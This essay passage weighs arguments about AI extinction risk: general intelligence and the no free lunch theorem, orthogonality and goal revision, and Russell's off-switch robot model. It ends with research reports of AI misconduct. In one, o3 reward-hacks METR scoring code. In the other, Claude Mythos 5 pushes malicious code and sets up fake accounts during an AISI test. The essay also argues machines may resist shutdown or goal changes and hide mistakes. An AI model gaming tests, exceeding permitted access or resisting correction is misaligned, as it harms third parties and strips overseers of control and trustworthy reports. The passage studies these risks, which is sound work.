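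LeCun and Mitchell contradict each other on goals. LeCun thinks engineers can build an intelligent machine that has no wish to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads to such a wish. Mitchell, however, thinks human intelligence can't easily be separated from attributes such as desires and a strong sense of selfhood and autonomy. A machine with those attributes might well object to being switched off.

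LeCun is reassured because he expects machines to lack human drives, and Mitchell because she expects a generally intelligent machine to have human judgement. Each view weakens the case for the other. Engineers can't count on leaving drives out if they come with general intelligence. But if engineers can choose a machine's goals freely, they can also choose bad ones, and the machine's good sense won't necessarily prevent harm. The two nevertheless argued on the same side in the 2023 Munk debate on whether AI poses an existential threat.

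## Does the no free lunch theorem rule out general intelligence?

Chollet in 2017, and LeCun and his co-authors in 2026, argued that no intelligence is general. They cited the no free lunch theorem, a proof that all search or learning methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. If the theorem ruled out general intelligence, engineers could never build the broadly competent machine that the extinction argument starts from.

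### What the theorem proves

David Wolpert and William Macready proved the theorem in 1997 for search problems, in which a method tries options one after another and looks for a good one. The method can use what it has found so far to choose its next option, but it never tries the same option twice. Their result is that

Σ P(d | f, m, a), summed over every problem f, is the same for every method a.

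Here f is a problem, which gives a value to each of a finite number of options, and m is the number of options that method a has tried. d is the list of values it has found, and P is the probability of finding exactly that list. If every problem is equally likely, all methods have the same chance of finding good values.

Suppose each of three boxes either contains a prize or is empty, and a player may open two. There are eight possible arrangements, and the player will find at least one prize in exactly six of them, whichever box they open first and however they choose the second.

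Wolpert had proved a similar result about learning a year earlier. Three coin flips can show how it works. A guesser sees the first two flips and has to predict the third. The eight possible sequences of heads (H) and tails (T) are equally likely.

| Sequence | Always guess heads | Repeat the last flip | Guess the opposite of the last flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | right | right | wrong |
| HHT | wrong | wrong | right |
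| HTH | right | wrong | right |
| HTT | wrong | right | wrong |
| THH | right | right | wrong |
| THT | wrong | wrong | right |
| TTH | right | wrong | right |
| TTT | wrong | right | wrong |
| Total right | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Any other rule would also get four right. Each of the four possible openings (HH, HT, TH and TT) has two continuations, and a rule is right about exactly one of them. A guesser with unlimited computing power would do no better.

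The result depends on treating all eight sequences as equally likely. Suppose the coin tends to land the same way every time, so that HHH and TTT each have a probability of 3/8 and the other six sequences 1/24 each. "Repeat the last flip" is now right five times in six, "always guess heads" half the time, and "guess the opposite" only one time in six. Repeating the last flip still fails on four of the eight sequences, but those four are now rare.

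### From the theorem to specialised intelligence

Yudkowsky quotes Chollet's argument in a reply on MIRI's website. Chollet claimed that we know "for a fact", from the theorem, that general intelligence doesn't exist. He reasoned that if no method beats chance on all problems, we can understand a problem-solving method only in relation to a specific problem. He thought observation supported this, since the AI of 2017 played Go or sorted images into 10,000 categories, an octopus is specialised in being an octopus, and a human is specialised in being human.

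Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem partly to reject any definition of AGI that covers everything computable, as the Legg-Hutter measure does. They restate the theorem in terms of energy, arguing that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero.

But this is a different claim from the one Wolpert and Macready proved. Their theorem applies equally to a method with unlimited energy. The energy version also assumes that work on one task doesn't help with others, yet the hours a child spends learning to read also help with history and chemistry. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can improve a system's performance when the tasks have something in common.

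They also argue that specialists will beat generalists. A method does well only if its assumptions fit its problems, so they expect a system that concentrates on one kind of problem to do better than one that also has to handle unrelated ones. They find the same pattern in biology, where an animal with traits for many environments rarely has the best combination for any one of them, and in markets, where competition eliminates firms that perform badly. Humans don't fit the biological pattern well, since they live in nearly every climate and have displaced many animals that were more specialised.

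The coin example supports the first half of this argument. "Repeat the last flip" succeeds only because the coin tends to repeat itself. But a method's assumption can be very broad, for example that the future will resemble the past, and the theorem doesn't imply that narrower assumptions are better.

If the theorem counts against general intelligence, it also counts against LeCun's proposed Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. On average across all possible problems, such a system would learn no faster than a random guesser, and a person would be no more capable than a cat. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid this result by counting only useful tasks. Proponents can do the same, because the extinction argument is about a machine that does well in the world people live in. Being unable to learn patternless rules for switching on a lamp wouldn't make that machine less dangerous.

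### Yudkowsky's reply

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and said that citing it to establish the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". Yudkowsky quotes him and, like Legg and Hutter, objects that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem. He adds that the real world is orderly, and that in an orderly world some learners are more general than others.

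He starts with a coin that may be biased. Someone who has no idea how often it lands heads, and thinks every frequency from 0 to 1 equally likely, should use Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails,

probability that the next flip is heads = (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2).

The rule works as if the person had already seen one extra head and one extra tail. Before any flips, it gives heads a probability of 1/2. After four heads and no tails, it gives tails 1/6 rather than zero, since four flips are too few to show that the coin never lands tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads 151/227, or about 0.67.

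Yudkowsky next considers someone who believes, as the theorem assumes, that every sequence of flips is equally likely. After seeing a thousand heads in a row, this person still thinks the next flip is 50–50, because a thousand heads followed by a tail is as likely as a thousand and one heads. Laplace's rule would give heads a probability of 1001/1002. Treating all sequences as equally likely is therefore not a neutral starting point, because it rules out learning from experience.

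Laplace's rule isn't the best rule for every coin. If the coin is fair, a person who knows this will do slightly better. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, a rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 is right from the first flip. But Laplace's rule will probably get to around 3/4 within a dozen flips and close to 0.73 within a couple of hundred. It will also adapt to a coin that lands heads only 7% of the time, which the fixed rule would predict very badly. Laplace's rule performs well on many different coins without prior information about any of them.

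People can notice patterns that counting misses. Yudkowsky gives the sequence HTTHTTHTT, which Laplace's rule treats as a coin that lands heads a third of the time, while a person soon sees the pattern and predicts each flip with near certainty. Yudkowsky ranks Solomonoff induction above people. This method considers every sequence a computer program could produce and gives more weight to those with shorter programs, though no real computer could run it.

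The table shows the probability that each of these four learners gives to heads after about 200 flips of three coins. For the last column, a coin lands heads whenever the next digit of pi is odd, and the learner has seen as many flips as it needs.

| Learner | 146 heads, 54 tails, no pattern | 14 heads, 186 tails, no pattern | HTT repeated 66 times, then H (the next flip is tails) | Odd digits of pi (the next flip is heads) |
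|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Laplace's rule | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.34 | about 0.5 |
| A careful person | about 0.73 | about 0.07 | almost 0 | about 0.5 |
| Solomonoff induction | about 0.73 | about 0.07 | almost 0 | almost 1 |

The fixed rule gives 0.73 in the last column by luck, and would give the same answer if the next digit were even. Otherwise, each learner can handle every coin that the one above it can, and at least one more, but it starts more slowly on the coins that suit the narrower learner. Yudkowsky describes the order as informal and claims it only for large differences, so two learners can each be better in different places.

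This seems a sound answer to Chollet's argument from the theorem. Yudkowsky accepts that we can understand human intelligence only in relation to a class of problems, but adds that the class may be extremely broad.

The reply doesn't settle how broad a real machine's abilities can be, given limited computation. The fixed rule needs no memory, Laplace's rule needs two running totals, and Solomonoff induction needs more computation than any physical machine could perform. On this question, Goldfeder and colleagues have a better argument than the theorem. Computer scientists have shown that in the worst cases even simple kinds of planning problem quickly become too hard to solve as they grow, and an agent that deals with fewer kinds of situation can avoid many of these cases. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude only that there is no reason to expect broad ability to take little computation, not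 that planning is impossible in practice.

### LeCun and Hassabis

The best-known exchange about general intelligence began on 15 December 2025 with an episode of the podcast The Information Bottleneck (*EP20*, 2025). LeCun said the idea "makes absolutely no sense", because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is specialised. In Fast Company's (2025) summary of his case, people are very good at social interaction and some physical tasks, but a calculator is faster and more accurate at arithmetic.

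The Decoder reports that LeCun also said people are bad at chess because they don't have enough memory to keep track of the huge tree of possible moves when looking far ahead.

Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that, in practice, the no free lunch theorem implies any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning. But he said generality is about what a system could learn in principle. He called human brains and the large AI models behind today's chatbots approximate Turing machines, and argued that such systems can learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

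Hassabis also drew the opposite conclusion from the chess example. He said Magnus Carlsen may not play perfectly, but people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right.

LeCun and his co-authors replied in their February paper that they were not confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that people have neither. They doubted that brains are approximate Turing machines, but thought it would make little difference if they were, because people have finite memory, time and attention.

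This is a good answer to the part of Hassabis's argument that relies on Turing machines, because a system that can compute anything in principle may still be able to learn very little. A cheap laptop with enough extra memory can also run any program, and nobody would call it generally intelligent for that reason. A person with a pencil and enough paper could carry out the steps of any program by hand, but would still have to find the right program, which is usually the difficult part.

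The answer is less effective against Hassabis's argument from invention. When LeCun and his co-authors compare what people can learn with the number of all possible problems, they weight each problem equally, as in the no free lunch theorem, and nearly all those problems have no pattern to learn. Hassabis's examples show that people can learn useful things far removed from anything their ancestors did. However, the 747 was the work of thousands of engineers who had books, tools and a century of earlier work, so it is stronger evidence of what people can do together than of what any single brain can do.

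### Applying the substitution test

Much of this exchange disappears when the phrase "general intelligence" does.

| Claim, restated | LeCun and his co-authors | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|
| A system with limited resources can be excellent at every computable task | No | No, it has to specialise to some degree |
| A human brain could learn anything computable, given unlimited time, memory and data | Doubtful, and beside the point | Yes, approximately |
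| People can learn a remarkably wide range of useful things | Yes | Yes |

They clearly disagree only about the claim in the middle row, which assumes unlimited time that no human or machine will ever have. On the third claim, Goldfeder and colleagues write that people can accomplish or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things", which is consistent with Hassabis's view. So the dispute about whether people have general intelligence is mostly about words.

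The two men also agreed more than their posts suggest about what machines still lacked. Fortune reports that in January 2026 Hassabis named several abilities that AI still needed to reach AGI, including learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory and planning. LeCun's criticisms of language models also include memory and planning. But Hassabis thought one or two more breakthroughs might be enough, and gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the decade.

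How wide a range of useful tasks one system can master, and how much worse it would perform than specialised systems, are empirical questions. The theorem doesn't settle them, because useful tasks are a small and orderly part of all possible tasks. LeCun and his co-authors expect a generalist to perform much worse than specialists. If they are right, the most capable machines will be specialists, and anyone who wanted a machine with many abilities would have to combine several of them. Otherwise, a single model could become better than people at most of what matters for gaining control.

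### Proteins and laundry

Goldfeder and colleagues wanted separate systems for folding proteins and folding laundry. In November 2026, two groups tested general-purpose models from the same family on tasks similar to each of these.

The protein work appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. The models designed new proteins by reasoning about them and writing ordinary computer code, work that biologists usually give to specialised AI. In one experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, each meant to attach to one of five target proteins. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. The company Onava tested 322 designs in a laboratory, and 35 attached to their targets. Every target had at least one success, but 18 of the 35 were for a single target and another target had only one.

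凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares GPT-6's results with those of RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary, adds a comparison for docking, the prediction of how a small molecule fits into a protein.

| Task | General-purpose model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Designing small proteins that attach to a target (laboratory) | GPT-6.2, with specialised help: 10.9% | RFdiffusion: 19%, in an earlier study |
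| Designing a protein around a required part (computer test) | OpenAI's internal model: 43.7%; GPT-6.2: slightly below RFdiffusion | RFdiffusion: 27.8% |
| Docking small molecules (computer test) | GPT-6.2: 93% | DiffDock-L: 50% |

The laboratory figures come from separate experiments, so they give only a rough comparison. Some of the scores on computer tests may reflect answers the models had memorised, as oaoage notes. The models are also weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, which is what AlphaFold does, so the main example in LeCun's paper still holds. But general-purpose models have come close to specialised ones, or overtaken them, on several related tasks, which shouldn't have happened if the proteins-and-laundry claim is read strictly.

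Extra training in a field can still help a general model. OpenAI had earlier adapted one of its models to biology, which gave it a modest advantage over the general GPT-5.4. It did better on six of eleven tasks in a test of biological research skills, according to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*.

Physical skill is harder for these models. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a tune on a toy piano, watering plants and fitting a part onto a cart. A model could practise each task five times but keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then tried the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout.

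GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 attempts, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra never failed at the piano, the abacus or the cart. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models put only five dishes in the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Moravec's paradox still seems to hold, since the models could add numbers on an abacus but could not load a shirt into a washing machine.

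华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports a similar division in tests of four slightly older language models in a different simulation. All four outscored specialised robot-control systems at following instructions and understanding space, but fell behind one such system, Paimon, at complicated movements such as opening doors and pouring. In one attempt, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until the researchers told it to use the handles. Mitchell says machines lack this kind of common sense, but the model needed only one sentence of advice to make up for it.

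Cost matters too. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks robot-control systems by their combined results on many tests. Language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system built specifically for robots. But on one set of tests with real robots, the best language model completed only one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success took about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Playground calculates that if progress continued at the pace of the previous three months, a short period from which to project a year ahead, the best model would complete about nine in ten within a year, in about three minutes and for $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter.

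Playground also suspects that AI companies have been training their language models specifically to control robots. The models control robots by writing code, so their robot skills should match their general coding skills, and for most models they do. But GPT-6.2 Astra scores 382 points higher than its coding results predict, on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies a system's odds of outscoring a rival by ten. Its general ability, as measured by other tests, doesn't explain the difference.

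If this suspicion is correct, LeCun and his co-authors are partly right about how machines acquire skills, because the models needed training that fitted the problem. But that training went into a model that can do many other things. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September version of the model set new records in software engineering, cybersecurity, science and computer use, and scored 98% on the hardest level of a research mathematics test. These results show little sign of the large loss in performance that LeCun and his co-authors expected from making a model more general.

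They could reply that the comparisons don't hold resources equal. OpenAI spent far more on its models than a university laboratory spends on a protein-design model. A specialist model trained on OpenAI's budget may well do much better, though nobody seems to have run the experiment. But companies have a reason to keep building general models, because they can spread the cost of training over millions of users with different needs.

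A general model also doesn't have to match a specialised system that it can use. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot. In the protein experiment, GPT-6.2 likewise left the sequences to specialised models. LeCun and his co-authors recommend combining systems in this way. For the extinction argument, a combination like this is nearly equivalent to a single general system.

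## Would a superintelligent machine reject a destructive goal?

In February 2021, Stuart Russell argued on the Munk Debates podcast that the pursuit of true AI is "one of the great existential risks of our time", and Melanie Mitchell argued against him. The wording of the motion comes from *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), a notice from CHAI, Russell's research centre. A good part of the debate concerned the word "intelligence", as Alex Flint recounts in *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, although the producers' summary, *Be it resolved* (Munk Debates, 2021), presents the dispute as mostly about how near machines are to human understanding.

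Mitchell argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people meant by an incomplete instruction. If a general-purpose AI burned up all the energy in the universe to complete a simple task it was given, she said, it would lack common sense that even humans have, so it would be a mistake to call it superhumanly intelligent. Russell replied with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a powerful system could pursue harmful goals as easily as beneficial ones. He added that it is very hard to put everything people mean by "good" into a single objective. CCC, the blog of a computing research body on whose council Mitchell sat, reports that he told the story of Midas and called for "a new foundation for AI".

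Flint thinks Russell and Mitchell meant different things by "intelligent". Russell used the word for systems that can flexibly influence the future in the service of many goals, and Mitchell used it for something closer to being friendly and helpful. Ordinary English allows both uses. Flint might hesitate to call a corporation intelligent if it pursued one rigid, short-sighted aim very effectively, but thinks the word fits the way a dog or a horse responds to a person, even though the animal has little influence on the future. Flint concludes that Russell and Mitchell did not really disagree about powerful machines or their dangers, and that they should have debated whether a machine with Russell's kind of intelligence but not Mitchell's would pose an existential risk.

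The substitution test partly supports Flint's conclusion that Russell and Mitchell had no real disagreement. If we call Russell's quality "steering power" and Mitchell's "good sense", her remark about the energy of the universe means that a machine with great steering power might lack good sense, which is what Russell fears. But if Mitchell also expects any machine with enough steering power to have good sense, she is making a prediction that Russell rejects. Flint does not report her making that prediction on the podcast, but Mitchell came close to it in 2019, when she suggested that a generally intelligent machine would pick up restraining values from human society. That is a claim about how abilities and values develop, and its truth doesn't depend on how we define "intelligence". So Flint seems right about much of what they said that day, but too quick to rule out a real disagreement.

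A reader of Flint's post pointed out a gap in the prediction. A capable AI may well distinguish what people say from what they mean when it carries out an instruction, but it wouldn't necessarily check its own basic goals for the same kind of mismatch and correct them. Similarly, a person may learn that their parents hoped they would want something else in life, and still want the same things as before.

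### Two kinds of intelligence in one argument

Whether a machine would examine its own goals is central to Müller and Cannon's objection to the extinction argument. They think both of its premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each:

1. AI with superhuman *general* intelligence is a realistic prospect and would escape human control.
2. Any level of *instrumental* intelligence can go with any goal.
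3. Therefore AI with superhuman intelligence of both kinds poses an existential risk.

General intelligence here means the kind humans have, but more of it. Instrumental intelligence is the ability to find good means to a given goal. When each premise specifies which sense it uses, the conclusion no longer follows. One could answer that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon reply that the second premise would then cover only part of the machine's intelligence, and the rest might still lead it to change its goals.

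They try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the machine greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains. People reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, often for ethical reasons. Even someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to think it a poor way to spend a life. The machine should be able to do the same, so proponents need a new argument for thinking that it could keep any goal at all.

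Both premises could instead be about instrumental intelligence. A superhuman Go program has plenty of it and is still harmless, so to become dangerous, a machine would have to look beyond its task to the wider situation. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagined a chess computer that realises it would play better if it had more computing power, a secure supply of electricity and no risk of destruction. That computer is thinking like the general. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can step back far enough to see that people might unplug it would not also consider whether chess is worth all this.

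Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with an imaginary, vastly improved Go program. Proponents suppose that it could work out that robbing a bank would let it bribe its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. They apparently also suppose that it could not work out that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that stabbing its opponent would hurt her and is best avoided. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to suppose the program could have the first two thoughts but not the last two.

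AIXI, the agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, is an awkward case for Müller and Cannon because, as they acknowledge, it cannot revise what it counts as reward. In theory, then, an agent can combine great breadth with a fixed goal. But no computer could run AIXI, so we can't infer from it whether a machine that people could build would combine the two.

Proponents might also defend the argument by adding an assumption. They could say that no goal is better than any other, so a machine would have nothing to discover by reflecting on its goals. Müller and Cannon reply that proponents haven't stated or defended this assumption, and that it would leave them unable to argue with someone who welcomed human extinction. Or proponents could say that a machine might realise its goal was wrong and still not be motivated to change it, as can happen with weak-willed people. Kant thought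 that greater rationality brings a stronger motive to act morally, and Hume denied it. Müller and Cannon doubt that a machine could have this insight without being motivated by it, and wonder whether a machine with no motivation at all would threaten anyone.

They still concede a good deal to the proponents, because they expect that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage, perhaps even cause a catastrophe, if people designed or used it badly.

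### How a machine would judge a new goal

The mathematician Olle Häggström defends the argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), where he holds that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Müller and Cannon had listed four ways a very intelligent agent might end up keeping a bad goal, and Häggström considers each.

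- **It cannot reflect on its goals.** Häggström rejects this, because a superintelligent machine can by definition do whatever thinking people can do.
- **It can reflect but doesn't.** He expects it to reflect sometimes. How often may depend on its design.
- **It reflects but never revises its goals.** He thinks this is nearly always what would happen.
- **It revises its goals but doesn't act on the new ones.** He rejects this too, because a machine's goal is simply whatever it acts to achieve.

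His case for the third possibility uses an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as it can. Something prompts it to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Since it hasn't changed its goal yet, it judges the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce. The figures in the table's first row are made up, and the second row follows an example of Häggström's.

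| Situation | Paperclips if it keeps its goal | Paperclips if it switches to preserving ecosystems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | 10^20 | 10^6 | It keeps its goal |
| A stronger AI will destroy it and any paperclips it finds unless it switches, and will make a mountain of paperclips if it does | about 0 | 10^17 | It switches |

In the second case, the machine gives up its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips. Häggström accepts that threats and bargains like this could make a machine change its goal, but otherwise expects it to protect the goal it has.

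The same reasoning answers the objection that the line is arbitrary. A superintelligent Go player could consider the claim that killing everyone has "negative utility". If utility means games of Go won, the claim is false, and an intelligent machine would reject it. If the claim means that killing everyone would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering, the machine could agree and carry on, because its goal is to win at Go.

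The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that things other than paperclips have value. Häggström answered that a machine that changed its goal for this reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until a worthier goal turns up". He later admitted that this answer is slightly circular, since it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal.

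The assumption that a machine would have one definite goal matters more than Häggström's brief admission suggests. People don't usually measure everything against a single goal, and he attributes their flexibility to confusion about what they want. It isn't obvious that today's language models have a single goal either, since they learn from a vast amount of human writing and then from training that rewards many kinds of behaviour. If a machine had several loosely held aims, reflection could change the balance between them, and the paperclip argument gives no way to predict where it would settle. Häggström reports a suggestion by the researcher Stuart Armstrong that fits this case, which is that reflection might tend to end at one of a limited number of goals. Engineers would then need to start a machine near a good one.

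Häggström also takes seriously moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. For moral realism to stop the paperclip maximizer, it would also have to be true that any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what is right, and that anyone who finds out is motivated to do it. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and Häggström calls their combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

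If the combination is true, Bostrom's argument about paperclips mostly fails, but people might still not be safe. He once considered that the true morality might be to produce as much pleasure as possible. In that case, a perfectly moral machine might convert human bodies into something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

Häggström is skeptical of the combination but gives it some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it. Suppose someone thinks the combination has a 30% chance of being true, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it is false. If the true morality would spare humanity, the overall risk is 0.7 × 20%, or 14%.

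### Possible minds and likely minds

People read the orthogonality thesis in a weak way and a strong way. In the weak reading, a highly capable mind could have almost any goal. In the strong reading, we can infer almost nothing about a machine's goals from its being highly capable, so a machine with harmful goals is likely. Bostrom states the weak version, since he writes "could in principle". Häggström's paperclip argument also supports the weak version, which refutes only the view that a capable machine must be good.

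The strong reading needs different evidence, because the number of conceivable goals doesn't affect how likely a harmful one is. A pack of cards can be in any order, but a new pack comes sorted because of how the factory makes it. Similarly, engineers don't pick a machine's goals at random. Nearly all of them want a machine that won't kill them, and they train it on text full of human concerns. A machine might even be unable to model people well without coming to share some of those concerns. On the other hand, engineers find it hard to specify what they want, and training rewards what they can measure.

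If Mitchell rejects the weak reading, she needs something like the Tall Order, or proof that a mind can't have certain abilities without certain values. If she rejects only the strong reading, she needs to show that the ways people build machines tend to give them decent values. That claim is much easier to defend, but it allows for some machines without decent values, and the extinction argument doesn't require a machine with harmful goals to be more likely than not.

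The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, replying to Mitchell, divides common sense into a factual kind (mice are smaller than elephants) and a moral kind (it is bad to murder your friend and take his belongings). High-functioning sociopaths are good at the factual kind and well aware of the moral kind, but aren't motivated by it. Byrnes expects the same of machines unless engineers make a specific effort and find new technical ideas. His example shows that even members of a species that evolved to live in groups can know what is moral without caring about it. But sociopaths are a minority, so a defender of Mitchell could reply that people who know what is moral usually do care about it.

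### The coffee robot

In 2019 LeCun shared on Facebook the article he wrote with Zador, which argues that intelligent machines need not want to dominate anyone. Russell, Yoshua Bengio and others joined the discussion. The forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces it.

Russell answered with a toy model in which a robot receives a reward only for fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off before it succeeds, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the reward is 1 and the human's chance of switching off the robot is p, the robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. The best policy is therefore to press the button, although nobody gave the robot hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

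LeCun replied that the robot would have no further reason to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards. He said they could also add safeguards later and, if those failed, people could physically attack the machine or build a second one solely to neutralise it. Zador added that attacking people is risky because they retaliate.

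We can add some of these replies to Russell's model. Let c be a penalty for harming the human, and r the chance that people retaliate in time to stop the coffee from arriving. Pressing the button is now worth 1 − r − c, so the robot presses it only if

r + c < p.

With p at 1%, a penalty of 0.5 is far more than enough to protect the human. So Russell was right that dangerous behaviour doesn't need a built-in drive, and LeCun was right that a suitable term in the objective can prevent it, though the designers have to think of that term. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. In the model, the force field harms nobody and provokes no effective retaliation, so it is worth the full 1 and the penalty doesn't discourage it. Russell replied that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things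 he wanted to avoid.

They then argued about Facebook, where LeCun was chief AI scientist. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved that clever people had already given a very powerful system the wrong objective. LeCun considered it an ordinary case of engineers noticing a problem and correcting it. He thought they might agree that nobody can predict every effect of an objective, so people must be able to change objectives and must do so when harm appears. He suggested that they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity, with an objective nobody could modify. Bengio's summary in the thread was that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was unwilling to take that risk.

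Häggström's argument makes it harder to rely on changing a machine's objective later. A machine that judges everything by its present objective has a reason to prevent a planned change to that objective, much as it has a reason to prevent being switched off. LeCun pointed out that engineers can alter a machine's objective directly, which nobody can do to a child or a company. This is an advantage only if engineers notice in time that something is wrong, and a machine that foresaw the change would have a reason to hide its mistakes.

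LeCun also said that subgoals motivate behaviour much more weakly than built-in objectives do, and gave orangutans as an example of an intelligent but solitary animal that doesn't try to dominate. But orangutans may have little to gain from domination, so they are weak evidence about an agent that would gain from it. He had a better reason not to be concerned in 2019, because essentially no AI system was autonomous then. He said that systems learned in advance and then carried out their task, with no way to deviate spontaneously. AI agents now work on long tasks by themselves, so researchers can look for this kind of behaviour directly.

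### Evidence from models that can tell what people want

Early cases of machines exploiting badly written objectives have little bearing on Mitchell's claim. One AI that played a boat-racing game had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, so it could not have known what its designers intended. Language models, by contrast, can usually describe what people want from them.

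*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the research organisation METR, gives examples of "reward hacking", which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program, and o3 wrote one that found the answer the scoring system had already worked out and interfered with the timing. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference. It cheated in 14 of 20 attempts at a version that described the work as helping scientists with real-world consequences. METR knows of only one similar case among the people who tried its tasks, although they could earn money for high scores.

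o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one broad set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on a set of AI research problems, where it could see the scoring code. On one of those problems it eventually cheated in every run. These figures come from a pre-release version of o3, though METR saw similar results in the released one. On some tasks o3 reliably said that its actions fit the user's intention, so it may have misunderstood what the user wanted. It may also have treated a test as a game in which tricks are allowed, and the supposed real-world consequences were rather obviously artificial. The cheating did little harm, and o3 described it openly.

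The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a more serious case in July 2026. AISI (2026) reports that during a test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, though nobody was harmed. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's safeguards for generally released models were off. In 9 of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people or organisations.

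eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* gives the totals for all the models AISI tested: 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In August, AISI urged caution in interpreting the incident, partly because of how it had designed the test. It also didn't know when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports.

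Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated copies of the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

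The bad reasoning about simulated people looks like a factual mistake, though a convenient one. The attacks that the model itself described as harmful are closer to what Russell and Häggström would expect. Still, a model that answers a direct question correctly may not produce the same thought in the middle of a long task. In Mitchell's own experiments, models often contradicted themselves from one test to the next. METR's result is less open to this objection, since o3 disowned a plan it had already produced. But the question came only after the plan, and o3 might have planned differently if it had considered the question first.

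Neither model seems to have had a destructive final goal. Each was trying to complete the task people had given it. The results therefore support the Midas worry, that a machine will pursue an assigned goal by means nobody wanted, much more than the worry that a machine will have a bizarre goal of its own.

These examples don't show that models generally behave this way. In 34 of its 43 runs, Mythos 5 took no unsanctioned action against outsiders. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed cases. But AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in every one of its tests of hacking ability. Instructing a model to break into things may also encourage it to break other rules.

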